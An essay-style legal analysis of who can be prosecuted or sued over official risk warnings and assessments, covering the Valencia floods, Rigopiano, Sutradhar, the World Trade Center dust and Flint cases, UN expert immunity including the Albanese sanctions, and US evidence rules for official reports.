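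In later orders she wrote that officials had spent time on absurd legal arguments over whether they could tell people to stay indoors, and had not used any other means of warning the public before 20:11. A second phone alert at 20:57 told people in four districts to stay at home, keep away from rivers and ravines, and move to upper floors. The judge thought this message much better but extremely late, and it did not go to every affected district. The wording mattered because water filled ground-floor homes and underground car parks, endangering people who knew only to stay off the roads. In October 2026 the judge saw "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, on the southern edge of Valencia city, and she faulted the text of the alert as well as the delay, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026).

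The two suspects' lawyers argue that other bodies also had a part in the disaster, and they have sought the phone records of the central government's delegate in Valencia to show what information was circulating that afternoon. The judge has refused to order the release of the records. In her order of 10 September 2026, reported by Diari La Veu del País Valencià, she held that both suspects became guarantors when the region activated its flood plan, because the plan made its directors responsible for monitoring the ravines.

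#### The president who had no legal duty

Carlos Mazón, then Valencia's regional president, spent several hours at lunch with a journalist on the day of the 2024 floods. In February 2026 the judge asked the regional high court to pursue Mazón, since only that court could do so while he sat in the regional parliament. She cited "absolute negligence" and called his retreat to a private dining room "a decisive factor in the deadly human toll", according to AFP's *Spanish judge moves to try ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026).

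The high court refused unanimously. According to El Cronista, it found that regional emergency law gives the president no specific duties in running an emergency, so Mazón was not a guarantor and could not be guilty of homicide by omission. The judge had suggested that if Mazón had intervened in the sending of the alert, the case would concern an act rather than an omission. The high court called that conjecture. It added that criticism of the lunch might matter politically or morally but had no criminal relevance.

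Mazón has since joined the case as a party, without testifying, to argue that no individual death can be traced to his conduct and that the contents of the alert were agreed collectively. The judge replied that this defence incriminates Pradas, who had authorised the alert. An attempt to extend the case to the mayors of the flooded towns also failed. In November 2026, the judge declined to open exploratory investigations of them because they had not been guarantors either (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*). She was then looking into a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of the danger at the Forata dam.

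#### The forecasters as witnesses

The weather service, Aemet, initially came under criminal suspicion. In November 2024 Manos Limpias, a group that uses the courts for political campaigns, filed a complaint against the head of Aemet and against Argüeso. A Valencia court opened preliminary proceedings against Aemet and the Júcar river authority, which measures river levels in the region (Spanish News Today, *Spanish weather agency under investigation for reckless homicide following DANA*, 2024). The first judge gave up the case, reasoning that neither body could be responsible for the whole death toll. Manos Limpias noted in its own complaint that the red warning had gone out at eight in the morning, twelve hours before the phone alert.

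Ruiz Tobarra has never treated Aemet's forecasters as suspects in the main investigation. Some parties, including organisations acting for victims, repeatedly asked her to pursue the weather agency and the river authority. She refused, and the provincial court upheld her refusals. These parties argued that the two agencies had left the emergency centre without information at the critical hours, and a 220-page Civil Guard report partly supported this claim. Ruiz Tobarra called the report "erroneous and incomplete". According to ARA's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025), she said that Aemet had supplied exact rainfall figures in real time and that the river authority had sent rain warnings throughout the afternoon.

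José Ángel Núñez, Aemet's head of climatology in the region, testified as a witness that a red warning is very exceptional and that it was "incomprehensible" that the regional government had asked only for caution on the roads, according to ARA's *Aemet's head of climatology*. Aemet's forecast became evidence against the officials who received it, though it might have exposed Aemet to legal action if it had come late or been too mild.

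The investigation has no end date. The judge extended it by six months in September 2026, and Pellicer Terol (2026), in *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos*, counted 690 statements and reported that several lawyers doubted it could close before April 2027. Nobody has yet stood trial, so the judge's view of the evidence remains an accusation that a court may reject. Causation may be the hardest point, because a court could ask, for each victim, when the water arrived and whether an earlier message would have got that person upstairs in time.

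### The missing avalanche map at Rigopiano

On 18 January 2017, an avalanche destroyed the Hotel Rigopiano at Farindola, in the same Italian region as L'Aquila, and killed 29 people. Prosecutors were concerned with the region's lack of an avalanche hazard map (CLPV, from its Italian initials), which would have shown where avalanches could reach. In August 2026 the appeal court in Perugia, which had heard the case after an earlier appeal judgment was partly overturned, gave its reasons. It named the lack of a map as the main cause of the disaster, according to Zazoom's *Rigopiano cosa dicono le motivazioni dell’appello bis e cosa succede ora* (2026).

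That finding assumes that someone would have drawn the map, that the map would have marked the hotel's site as dangerous, and that an authority would then have refused permission for the building, closed it in winter or emptied it that day. In the L'Aquila appeal, the judges asked for evidence of how each victim had reacted to words they had heard. At Rigopiano, the court had to consider how institutions would have reacted to a map that nobody had made. Officials can be expected to act on a hazard map, though, because regulations often require it, while a family deciding where to sleep has no such obligation.

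Perugia's chief prosecutor, Sergio Sottani, appealed the judgment to the Court of Cassation on 9 October 2026. The Perugia court had convicted some defendants, but it did not hold the former mayor, Ilario Lacchetta, responsible and acquitted Enrico Colangeli, an official in the town's technical office. According to Caldi (2026), in *RIGOPIANO*, Sottani argues that the mayor, as guarantor of public safety, had duties of prevention even without the map. He argues that Colangeli was also a guarantor under local government law, and that his job included sitting on the town's avalanche commission. He also argues that the time limit for prosecuting multiple negligent homicide should be doubled, as it already is for negligent disaster, which would affect all the defendants.

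If a missing hazard assessment excuses the people who would have had to act on it, local authorities are legally safer when nobody has studied the hazard. Sottani's reading removes that advantage, but it also requires a mayor with no avalanche training to recognise a danger that the region's experts had not mapped.

### Those who assess and those who decide

| Case | Statement or silence | Who faced charges or investigation | Legal theory | Position in December 2026 |
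|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2010 | Tsunami alert cancelled, no evacuation order | Naval hydrographic officers, emergency managers, a deputy minister | Negligent homicide | Ended in 2016 without a verdict |
| Whakaari, 2019 | Raised alert level, but tours continued | Owners, tour operators, GNS Science, the emergency agency | Workplace safety duties | GNS Science admitted failing its hired pilots; charge against the emergency agency dismissed |
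| Valencia, 2024 | Phone alert twelve hours after the red warning | Two regional emergency chiefs | Negligent homicide and injury by omission | Investigation open |
| Rigopiano, 2017 | No avalanche hazard map | Officials, including the mayor and a municipal technician | Negligent homicide and disaster | Prosecutor's appeal before the Court of Cassation |

None of the four cases has produced a final conviction of a scientist for getting an assessment wrong. Prosecutors have mainly pursued people with the power to order an evacuation, send an alert or close a building. Similarly, the power company executives prosecuted over the Fukushima nuclear accident had received a forecast rather than written it. The L'Aquila indictment looks exceptional in charging outside experts over what they had said in an advisory meeting. The conviction of De Bernardinis, an emergency official who had misinformed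 the public, was more typical.

Scientific bodies and their officers can also face charges, as when Chilean prosecutors charged SHOA's officers and WorkSafe charged GNS Science. Legal exposure seems to depend on the task the law assigns, whatever the person's profession. A forecaster's duty usually ends with passing a warning to an emergency centre, but some oceanographers must also alert the public. On this view, agencies that both assess a danger and issue the public alert are the most exposed, even though combining the two jobs can get warnings out minutes sooner.

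The rule also protects some powerful people. Mazón led the government that sent the late alert, but the law had put a minister in charge of the emergency plan. Mazón was therefore safer from prosecution than the subordinate who signed the message, even though he could have overruled everyone. Legislators could change this by giving heads of government explicit duties in a declared emergency, but few have an incentive to do so.

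Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and because all four led to charges or an investigation, they leave out the many failed warnings that no prosecutor pursued. They also show that a scientist can avoid conviction and still face long or repeated legal proceedings. The Chilean defendants waited years for an outcome, and GNS Science spent more than two years under charges before pleading guilty. In Spain, private organisations can file criminal complaints and take part in the prosecution, so Aemet has had to rely on judges repeatedly rejecting the same request.

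## Civil suits against governments and public scientific bodies

Victims can sue for compensation without waiting for a prosecutor. However, most claims over a wrong official risk statement fail, usually before the court hears evidence on whether the speaker was careless. Judges often decide that the speaker owed the claimant no duty of care. In the United States, the claimant must also overcome the government's immunity.

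### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

From the early 1970s, UNICEF and other donors paid for wells across rural Bangladesh so that people could stop drinking pond water that carried disease. The well water was low in bacteria, and infant deaths fell. But many of the wells brought up arsenic, which occurs naturally in the sediments of the Bengal delta. According to the summary of the resulting case in InforMEA, a UN-run database of environmental law, between 35 million and 77 million people were at risk.

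In 1992 the British Geological Survey, part of the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), reported on groundwater in one region of Bangladesh. Its scientists had tested for 31 trace elements, but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful hard lumps on his hands and feet, blamed the well water and sued NERC in London. *Toxic torts*, by the geographers Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, describes the suit as a sample case for 512 clients of his law firm.

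*Duties of care* (Tettenborn, 2006) separates Sutradhar's two complaints: that the scientists had carelessly failed to test for arsenic, and that they had carelessly said there was none. The House of Lords rejected both. It held that the scientists had no duty to test the water for anything, because they did the survey for Britain's aid ministry and nobody had asked them whether the water was fit to drink. The judges also found no statement in the report that the water was free of arsenic. The report listed the elements tested and did not mention arsenic, so in their view no reader could suppose that anyone had looked for it.

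Commentators disagreed about whether the harm was foreseeable. The law firm Thompsons' *Hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning* says it was not, because nobody knew that the wells contained arsenic. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a Cambridge Law Journal note on the earlier appeal, says that the Bangladeshi authorities "reasonably and foreseeably" took the report to mean that the water was safe. Foreseeability alone would not have been enough, because Sutradhar also needed proximity, a close enough relationship with the scientists. He had never heard of their report, and they had no power to supply his water or warn him about it. One of the judges, quoted in the case note *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, thought the claim "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle". Carelessness would also have been hard to prove, since the accepted view at the time was that such water did not need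 testing for arsenic.

Lord Justice Clarke made the best argument for Sutradhar in his dissent when the Court of Appeal struck out the claim in 2004. A Canadian consultant had given evidence that Bangladesh's government relied heavily on foreign organisations to collect and analyse its data. If so, a foreign survey might be the closest the water would come to a safety test, and the scientists should have considered the people drinking it when they chose what to test for and how to report the results. Clarke said only that the point was new enough to deserve a trial, not that Sutradhar should win. A High Court judge had also wanted a trial, partly because NERC had withheld documents.

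This argument shows convincingly that people in Bangladesh might depend on the report, but it does less to establish what the scientists had undertaken to do. The inspector in the English air crash case had certified that a particular aircraft was fit to fly, and it would not have flown without such approval, whereas the geologists had approved nothing. A survey that lists its measurements and claims nothing more is hard to treat as a promise of safety, though a reader without scientific training may not notice what the list omits.

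Clarke's argument also weakens with each additional body between the scientists and the victim. Atkins and his co-authors objected that aid agencies can therefore pass responsibility through governments, with enough steps in between that nobody is accountable for the result. UNICEF was no easier to sue, because treaties give UN bodies legal immunity. One critic, quoted by the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, said the ruling left nobody responsible for the suffering of millions.

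### Suing the United States government

Congress gave up part of the federal government's immunity from lawsuits, known as sovereign immunity, in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. Two of the Act's exceptions bar most claims about official risk statements.

One exception, for discretionary functions, defeated the South Carolina tomato grower and also protects weather forecasters. In November 1980 a storm off Massachusetts drowned several lobstermen after the National Weather Service prepared its forecast without wind readings from a broken buoy. A trial judge awarded the families $1.25 million. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court overturned the award because deciding how well to maintain the buoys, and how far to rely on them, involved choices about policy and resources.

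The other exception covers claims arising from misrepresentation or deceit. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple had paid too much for a house after a federal agency carelessly overvalued it. The Supreme Court ruled that the exception applies to careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so it can bar a claim based entirely on someone's reliance on a false statement by an agency.

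The exceptions do not cover everything a federal employee says. In 1962 an airliner crashed while landing in fog in New York after air traffic controllers failed to tell the crew that visibility had dropped. An appeal court held the government liable in *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), treating the failure as carelessness in an operational task. Unlike most public forecasters, the controllers were speaking to one crew at a critical moment and were required by their procedures to report the change.

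Flood forecasters have further legal protection in the United States. Under the Flood Control Act of 1928, the federal government bears no liability "of any kind" for flood damage. Businesses in Kansas City sued over the flood of 1951, saying that officials' reassurances had persuaded them not to move their property, but an appeal court held in 1954 that the Act barred the claim. The protection is unconditional, so it applies even when forecasters are careless. New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act of 2002 had a narrower rule, which shielded people performing emergency functions from damages claims unless they had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

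### The air near the World Trade Center

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead and other toxic materials, and the wreckage burned for months. On 18 September the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quoted its head, Christine Todd Whitman, reassuring New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA's inspector general later found that a quarter of the bulk dust samples taken by that date had contained asbestos at levels that posed a significant health risk. These results did not directly contradict Whitman, because the samples were of dust rather than air, but people returning to dusty homes or digging through rubble would have wanted to know about them.

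The inspector general also compared drafts of the press releases with the published versions. The White House Council on Environmental Quality had suggested changes that removed cautionary wording. One headline about "testing" sites for environmental hazards was changed to one about reassuring the public. Officials also cut a reference to new samples with higher asbestos levels and added a quotation saying that people could safely go back to work in the financial district.

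Five people who had worked at the site with little or no protection for their lungs, including a paramedic and a National Guard medic, brought one suit. Another group sued on behalf of people who lived, worked or went to school in lower Manhattan and Brooklyn. The Federal Tort Claims Act offered little hope for claims over false statements, so both groups made constitutional claims against officials personally. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, and courts read this as protecting people from bodily harm caused by outrageous official conduct. An official is liable only for behaviour that "shocks the conscience", and carelessness never meets that standard.

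On 2 February 2006, two judges of the same New York court reached opposite conclusions about the same press releases. Alvin Hellerstein dismissed the site workers' case, stressing the need to get the city working again. Deborah Batts allowed the residents' claim against Whitman to proceed, reasoning that knowingly false reassurance from the agency responsible for protecting public health was plainly shocking.

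In *Lombardi v. Whitman* (2007), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, sided with Hellerstein. It assumed for the sake of argument that the officials had known their statements were false, but found no violation because they had been working with rapidly changing information and had to weigh the danger of the dust against the dangers of panic, disorder and economic collapse. The judges held that when officials have to reconcile competing duties in a disaster, only an intent to cause harm can shock the conscience.

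The court also doubted that the site workers could prove causation. They would have had to show that they had read or heard the statements, that they would otherwise have refused to work without proper masks, and that the smoke and dust had not been enough warning. The Italian courts considered similar questions about each victim in L'Aquila, but in this case no judge heard evidence on them.

A year later the same court ordered the dismissal of the residents' claims against both Whitman and the EPA, according to ELR's digest of *Benzman v. Whitman*. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Appeals Court Dismisses 9/11 Suit against Former EPA Chief* (2008), the judges thought Whitman could realistically either accept the White House's guidance and reassure the public or disregard it. They did not need to decide whether she had chosen wisely.

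### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014, officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city's supply from treated Detroit water to water from the Flint River, mainly to save money. The river water was 19 times more corrosive than Detroit's, and the city did not add the chemicals that protect pipes, so lead dissolved into the drinking water. State and city officials kept saying that the water was safe. Residents sued officials personally under a federal statute that allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights.

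In *Guertin v. Michigan* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed claims over Flint's contaminated water to go ahead against seven officials. They included Bradley Wurfel, the state environment department's spokesman, who had told the public that the water was safe and had belittled scientists who disagreed. Wurfel argued that the World Trade Center rulings protected him. The court rejected this, chiefly because the New York officials had been balancing competing public interests in an urgent crisis, while Flint's officials had months to reconsider and, on the facts alleged, no good reason to continue. The court accepted saving money as a legitimate aim but said it could not justify contaminating a whole city's water for over a year.

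The New York plaintiffs had also alleged that officials knew their statements were false, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the different results. It also mattered that terrorists had created the dust in Manhattan, whereas Flint's officials had caused lead to enter the water and then, according to the complaint, concealed it. Flint residents were also legally required to take and pay for city water unless they had an approved well or spring. The court compared them with patients whom government-funded researchers had exposed to radiation while telling them it was treatment.

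Which officials stayed in the case depended on what they knew. Two state regulators, Stephen Busch and Michael Prysby, remained defendants. The water plant's quality supervisor had warned them that the plant was not ready. A few days later, Busch drafted a talking point saying that the department was satisfied with the city's ability to treat the water.

The court dismissed the claims against four health department officials, though it criticised their conduct. When a local paediatrician found that more children had high levels of lead in their blood, the department's director asked for proof that the rise was seasonal. A data specialist repeated the analysis, found a smaller rise and told a colleague that the result was "not for the public". The judges saw unjustified scepticism and a failure to speak up, but no action by these officials that had caused anyone to drink the water. This part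 of the ruling matters most for scientific bodies, because their staff are more likely to defend a mistaken assessment for too long than to contaminate a water supply and lie about it.

*Guertin* did not establish that anyone had lied, because the case was at an early stage, when judges must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. One judge, dissenting in part, thought the complaint did not support the claim that Wurfel had knowingly lied. The full court declined to rehear the appeal, and concurring judges stressed how early the case was, according to the legal research service Midpage's *Shari Guertin v. Michigan*.

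The state and other defendants then settled, so no jury decided whether the officials were liable. The fund came to $626.25 million, $600 million of it from the state (Michigan Senate Democrats, 2026). The court-appointed administrator proposed awards of between about $1,000 and $100,000, with the largest going to children who had been under six and had documented high lead levels (Michigan Public, 2025). The first payments, for property damage, went out in December 2025. Nearly a year later, thousands of people were still waiting to learn their award amounts (Carmody, *Thousands of Flint water settlement claimants may learn award amounts this week*, 2026). The criminal cases had ended years earlier with a Michigan Supreme Court ruling (ABC News, *Michigan AG releases Flint water crisis report*, 2026).

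Residents of Benton Harbor, another Michigan city with lead in its water, have since relied on *Guertin* in their own suit. *Guertin* would be much harder to use against federal officials. The statute that Flint residents sued under covers only people acting under state authority, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court made it very difficult to bring new kinds of constitutional damages claims against federal employees.

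### Compensation and silence

Critics object that these rules leave injured people with nothing, even when officials have deceived them. The Center for Effective Government's *Court Picks Illusion of Safety over Protecting Public* argued that *Lombardi* put the government's protection from liability ahead of the public's right to know about environmental dangers. In England, Lord Bingham, a senior judge, wrote that the law's first loyalty is to the principle that wrongs should be remedied. Lord Hoffmann, who sat in the Sutradhar case, thought this begged the question, since the usual dispute is whether the law should treat the conduct as a wrong. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2012), Hoffmann also doubted that judges could predict how new liabilities would change the behaviour of public bodies, and thought Parliament should decide whether to spend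 public money in this way.

The usual argument against liability is that it would make officials say less. The judges in *Lombardi* feared that officials facing lawsuits over incomplete, confusing or mistaken information might "default to silence" during an emergency. Their concern was reasonable because the Constitution does not generally require officials to warn anyone, so officials who could be liable for speaking would be safer staying silent.

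This argument is strong for honest mistakes but weaker on the facts the court assumed, that officials knew their reassurances were false. Site workers would have been better off with no statement than with a false one. A rule that protected honest errors but allowed suits over deliberate falsehoods would answer much of the objection. But a claimant can allege knowledge long before anyone can prove it, and the official may then spend years handing over emails and giving evidence. The judges were also predicting how officials would behave, without evidence that lawsuits had ever silenced any.

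Legislators can compensate victims without deciding who was to blame. In 1987 a federal appeal court rejected claims by cancer victims who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada, where officials had told residents that the fallout was not dangerous. Three years later Congress apologised and offered payments of $50,000. In 2010 it passed a law providing medical care and compensation for people made ill by the World Trade Center dust. Such schemes spare victims from having to prove what officials knew, but they depend on political support, and the Bangladeshi villagers could not vote in the country whose government had paid for the survey.

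## Legal immunity of experts on international panels

Outside experts who advise the UN have legal immunity for what they say and write for it. This immunity is narrower than UNICEF's immunity from lawsuits. A defamation suit failed because of the experts' immunity, but only after years of litigation. In 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on a UN expert despite it.

### What Section 22 protects

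The immunity comes from the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 22 covers "experts on missions", people who carry out a task for the UN but are not on its staff. It entitles them to the privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Governments may not arrest them during the mission or seize their papers, and no court may hear a case against them over what they say, write or do in the course of the mission.

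The immunity for official words and acts has no time limit, so a company cannot sue a scientist over a UN panel's report after the scientist's term on the panel ends. It covers only official work and does not protect an expert who libels a neighbour in a private dispute.

Under Section 23, the immunity exists for the UN's benefit. The Secretary-General can waive it, and must do so if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. If the L'Aquila scientists had been advising the UN instead of the Italian government, the prosecutor would have needed a waiver before trying them for what they said at the meeting. After so many deaths, the Secretary-General would have been under heavy pressure to grant one.

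### Mazilu and the expert's own country

The convention does not define an expert on mission, and in the 1980s Romania used this gap against one of its own citizens. A UN human rights sub-commission had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member, to report on human rights and young people. When he missed its 1987 session, Romania said he had serious heart disease. Mazilu wrote to the UN that he was willing to travel, but that the authorities had refused him a permit and were putting strong pressure on him and his family. Romanian diplomats would not let UN staff visit him, calling the matter internal.

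Romania argued that a rapporteur who works for the UN only occasionally is not an expert on a mission. It also argued that even if Mazilu were one, his protection would begin only when he set off on a journey for the UN, and would not apply in the country where he lived. The UN asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), its principal court, for an opinion. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989), the judges unanimously found that Section 22 covered Mazilu.

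The judges reasoned from the purpose of the rule, which is to let the UN give tasks to outsiders and guarantee their independence. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the nature of the task, not on whether the person has a contract, a salary or a reason to travel. The judges also noted that the UN had long treated members of its expert committees as experts on mission when they served in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates.

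To decide whether experts have immunity in their home country, the judges compared the treaty's provisions. The convention expressly denies government delegates immunity from their own state but makes no such exception for experts. Several countries had also joined with reservations, which are conditions limiting what a state accepts under a treaty, to withhold certain privileges from their own nationals or residents. Those reservations would have been pointless if the convention gave experts no protection at home.

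This part of the opinion matters most to scientists, because their own governments and courts are the most likely to pursue them. The opinion did little for Mazilu. ICJ advisory opinions are not normally binding, and Romania had refused in advance to treat one on this convention as decisive. Mazilu had already sent the report out of the country in instalments, through various channels. Romania's government fell a week after the opinion, before it was clear whether it would comply.

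### Cumaraswamy and the magazine interview

Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he gave an interview to the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* about complaints that business interests had manipulated the Malaysian courts. Two companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, and other claimants followed.

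The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. Malaysia's foreign minister gave the High Court his own certificate, which did not mention Annan's finding and left the judges to decide the question. The High Court refused to dismiss the case, and the higher courts let its decision stand.

The dispute was over who decides whether an expert's words are part of a mission. If national judges decide, an expert who criticises a country's courts depends on those courts for protection. In 1999 the ICJ gave the Secretary-General the leading role. Völkerrechtsblog's *US Sanctions against UN Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese Breach UN Immunities* (2026), an article on an international law blog, explains that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption, which national courts may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The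 ICJ found no such reasons in Cumaraswamy's case, since rapporteurs regularly spoke to the press and the magazine had identified him by his UN role.

The judges also held that Malaysia's government should have passed Annan's finding to its courts, that those courts should have settled the immunity question at the outset, and that Cumaraswamy should not have to pay any costs they had imposed on him. Malaysia, unlike Romania, had accepted that such an opinion would be decisive. In 2000, more than three years after the litigation began, the High Court in Kuala Lumpur followed the opinion and struck out one of the suits.

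The obvious objection is that the UN Secretary-General decides whether the UN's own expert can be sued. A company that an expert really had defamed would have to take its complaint to the UN, through whatever procedure the UN provided. The ICJ accepted this drawback because it would be worse for the UN if claimants could choose a friendly national court and keep an expert there for years, as the Malaysian proceedings had shown could happen.

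### AI, cancer and climate panels

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution contains nothing about immunity, but under the Mazilu opinion it did not need to. It establishes the panel "within the United Nations", with 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years and write an annual scientific assessment. The General Assembly appoints the members, who cannot be employees of the UN system. They closely match the committee experts the ICJ described in 1989, so a court in a country that has joined the convention should dismiss a suit against them over the annual assessment.

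A claimant might reply that the report is not the UN's work, since the UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That argument is weak because Section 22 exists to protect independent judgement, and Mazilu and Cumaraswamy did not need the UN's approval for their conclusions either.

The protection is less certain for outside experts whom the panel may consult informally, since someone who answers a few questions by email has probably not received a mission from the UN. The resolution also confines the panel to non-military uses of AI, so a member who gave an interview about autonomous weapons might be speaking outside the mission. Under Cumaraswamy, the Secretary-General would make the initial decision on whether the member was.

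The *International AI Safety Report* is not based on a treaty. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the British government provides its secretariat. Its authors have only the defences that any scientist has in the country where a claimant sues, such as arguing that they owe the general public no duty of care. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the UN panel. If he signed both reports and they gave the same probability of catastrophe, a national court should refuse to hear a suit over the UN report but could hear one over the *International AI Safety Report*.

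IARC's experts come under a 1947 convention, because IARC's parent body, the World Health Organization (WHO), is a specialized agency with its own members and budget, and the 1946 convention does not cover such agencies. The 1947 convention's annex on the WHO gives outside experts on WHO committees immunity for what they say and write in their official work. The United States never joined that convention. The US statute on international organizations gives immunity to the organizations' "officers and employees", which does not obviously include a university scientist who spends a week in an IARC working group. American members of the group that assessed glyphosate later received subpoenas from lawyers.

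The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 without a founding treaty. Most of its authors keep their jobs at universities and research institutes while they write. To claim immunity, an author sued over a chapter would have to argue that writing it was a mission for one of those two UN bodies. The ICJ's emphasis on an expert's task rather than their contract supports that argument, but an IPCC author has a weaker case than a member of the AI panel, whom the General Assembly appointed by name.

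### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar, became the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories in 2022. She reports on human rights, not risks, but has the same legal status as a scientist on a UN panel. In a July 2025 report, she named American companies, including Lockheed Martin and Chevron, and urged the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, to investigate and prosecute company executives. She had already supported arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister.

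On 9 July 2025, a week after the report, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, imposed sanctions on Albanese under an executive order against foreigners who help the ICC pursue Americans or Israelis without their countries' consent. He accused her of antisemitism and of supporting terrorism. Americans who give a sanctioned person money, goods or services risk fines and prosecution. Because so many payments pass through American institutions, the sanctions also affected her outside the United States. Several European banks refused her an account, and her husband's health insurer stopped paying her medical costs. Georgetown and Columbia universities cut their ties with her, and she could no longer travel to UN headquarters in New York.

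#### Whether the sanctions breached Section 22

Salvatore Davide argues in the Völkerrechtsblog article that they did. The United States has been a party to the convention since 1970, and in a 1967 study the UN interpreted "legal process" to include the acts of government departments as well as courts. In an October 2025 opinion about Israel, the ICJ added that a state may not disregard an expert's immunity based on its own view that the expert has abused it. Davide also quotes the United States' submission in the Cumaraswamy case, in which it argued that rapporteurs should lose their immunity "only in the clearest of cases".

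Davide's argument is weakest on whether a sanctions listing is a legal process. Nobody summoned Albanese before a court or an official, and the 1967 study is the UN's interpretation of its own privileges. The opening words of Section 22, which grant experts whatever immunities they need to work independently, support Davide better. It is hard to see how a rapporteur can work independently if a government may cut off her bank account because of what her reports recommend.

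No court has ruled on this question because the UN has not brought it to one. A spokesman for the Secretary-General called the sanctions unacceptable but added that special rapporteurs do not report to the Secretary-General, who has no authority over their work. Davide objects that the 1946 convention still makes the Secretary-General responsible for protecting them. The General Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an opinion.

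#### The family's lawsuit

Albanese asked the UN for permission to challenge the sanctions herself. It replied in January 2026 that it was "not in a position to authorize" a suit in an American court. The UN presumably treated the suit as its decision because a claimant has to answer questions and may face counterclaims, although immunity from being sued would not seem to prevent an expert from suing. Albanese's husband, Massimiliano Cali, and their daughter, an American citizen, sued instead.

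In *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), Judge Richard Leon accepted that the family could rely on Albanese's rights because her UN position kept her from asserting them. On 13 May he suspended the sanctions on free-speech grounds. Foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution, but Leon thought Albanese's connections to the country were substantial enough because she had lived there, owned a home in Washington with an American mortgage, and had an American daughter. Her recommendations to the ICC bound nobody, so the government was punishing her for her opinions.

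The government appealed two days later, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), and also took Albanese off the sanctions list, as Leon's order required. On 22 May the appeal court temporarily suspended most of the order. The Treasury put her back on the list on 27 May, according to Firmin's *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights* (2026).

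On 15 June the appeal court allowed the government to enforce the sanctions while the appeal is pending. The court left in place only the licences that let the family maintain or sell the home and let Albanese act as her daughter's parent. In *Cali v. Trump* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad, even if they own property in the United States. The family made no claim under the 1946 convention, and neither Leon nor Katsas considered it.

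Under Katsas's reasoning, most members of the AI panel would have no free-speech defence against similar sanctions, because at most two of the 40 can be Americans and most of the others live and work abroad. They would depend on Section 22 and on the UN's willingness to enforce it.

Americans have stronger legal protection. On 23 November 2026 a federal judge in New York permanently barred the government from punishing any American for sharing information with the ICC, three sanctioned Palestinian human rights groups or Albanese. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, as Hurowitz (2026) explains in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*. An American researcher can now send Albanese evidence without fear of a fine, but Albanese remains on the sanctions list.

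## How courts admit and weigh official assessment reports

A report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit between other people even if the experts who wrote it cannot be sued. American courts have the most elaborate rules on this, because juries there often decide the facts and judges screen what juries hear.

### How a Navy report reached a jury

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. American judges normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. A scientific panel's report is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that a chemical causes cancer, but not if the lawyer offers it only to show that the manufacturer had been warned.

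Under the public records exception in Rule 803(8) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party may offer a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Either side can do this in a civil suit, but only the defendant can in a criminal trial, so a prosecutor could not use this exception to put a regulator's findings about a dangerous product before a jury.

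For years judges disagreed about whether "factual findings" included conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), which arose from the 1982 crash of a Navy training plane in Alabama that killed both pilots. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power, and the manufacturer blamed the pilots. A Navy officer had investigated for six weeks and written that it was "almost impossible to determine exactly what happened", but that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another aircraft. The manufacturer offered that opinion as evidence, the trial judge admitted it, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

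The Supreme Court unanimously approved the admission of the officer's opinion. It held that a conclusion is admissible if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy, because any line between fact and opinion would be arbitrary. Even the finding that the engine had been running at reduced power was an inference, presumably from the wreckage. The court listed four factors for judging trustworthiness: how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the expectation of litigation might have biased the report. Another judge had excluded a similar Navy report because its author was inexperienced in a highly complex field.

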